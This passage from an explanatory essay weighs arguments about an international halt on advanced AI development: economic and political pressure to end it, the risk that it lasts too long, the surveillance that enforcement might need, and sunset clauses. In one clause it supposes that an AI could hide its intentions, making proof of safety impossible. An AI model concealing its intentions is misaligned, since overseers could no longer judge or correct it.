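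Economic pressure to end a halt would probably grow while it lasted. Barnett expects people to become more dependent on AI in work, the military and private life, and companies to lobby against restrictions, perhaps with the help of persuasive AI. A war between the United States and China could end cooperation overnight, even if both governments still believed in the danger. Barnett would reduce the economic pressure by letting people keep using existing systems, as MIRI's treaty does.

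### Whether a halt could last too long

Opponents of a long pause fear that it would last too long. In a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023, one contributor saw a 10 to 50 per cent chance that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed date for lifting them. Governments might well demand proof of safety before lifting a ban, but if an AI could hide its intentions, it might be decades before anyone could supply that proof. People who wanted to protect their jobs would also defend the ban. A ban on a less important technology has already outlasted its original term. Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops in 2005, and parliament has repeatedly extended it.

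The objection becomes more serious as training gets cheaper. If an ordinary computer could eventually produce a dangerous AI, a government trying to prevent this would have to monitor everyone who owned one. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagined a society that prevents cheap weapons of mass destruction by making every citizen wear a necklace with cameras and microphones. Carlsmith supports restraint but says that the surveillance needed to be highly confident that nobody was secretly improving algorithms would be "extremely scary".

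A commenter objected to Barten that an authority able to prevent forbidden AI forever would have to be more stable than any state in history, and that its leaders could use the same powers against dissidents. Barten replied that people would keep their democracies and their freedom of speech. Some companies and researchers would lose the freedom to do certain things, as they do under many other laws, but developers could still build AI they had shown to be safe, Barten said. This reply fairly describes a halt enforced by inspecting large data centres, but it is less convincing for one that requires finding single chips. The commenter could not see how to design an institution that could do that without also being able to stifle dissent.

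Another participant in the forum debate answered that states would almost certainly give up a pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. That is plausible, but it reassures only people who want a temporary halt. If governments stop enforcing the halt when enforcement becomes too intrusive, it ends at about the time when cheap training has made it most necessary. Anyone who relies on permanent prevention therefore has to accept either the surveillance or the risk that the system will fail, while people who want to buy time can plan for the halt to end but have to finish the alignment work before it does.

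Carlsmith suggests limiting the danger of abuse by dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring them to work openly, and adding sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it. Sunset clauses do not always work as planned. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Congress gave investigators wider powers to demand business records. These powers were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept renewing them until 2020. A legislature might likewise renew a halt out of habit long after developers had learned to build safe AI, or it might let the halt lapse before alignment was solved.
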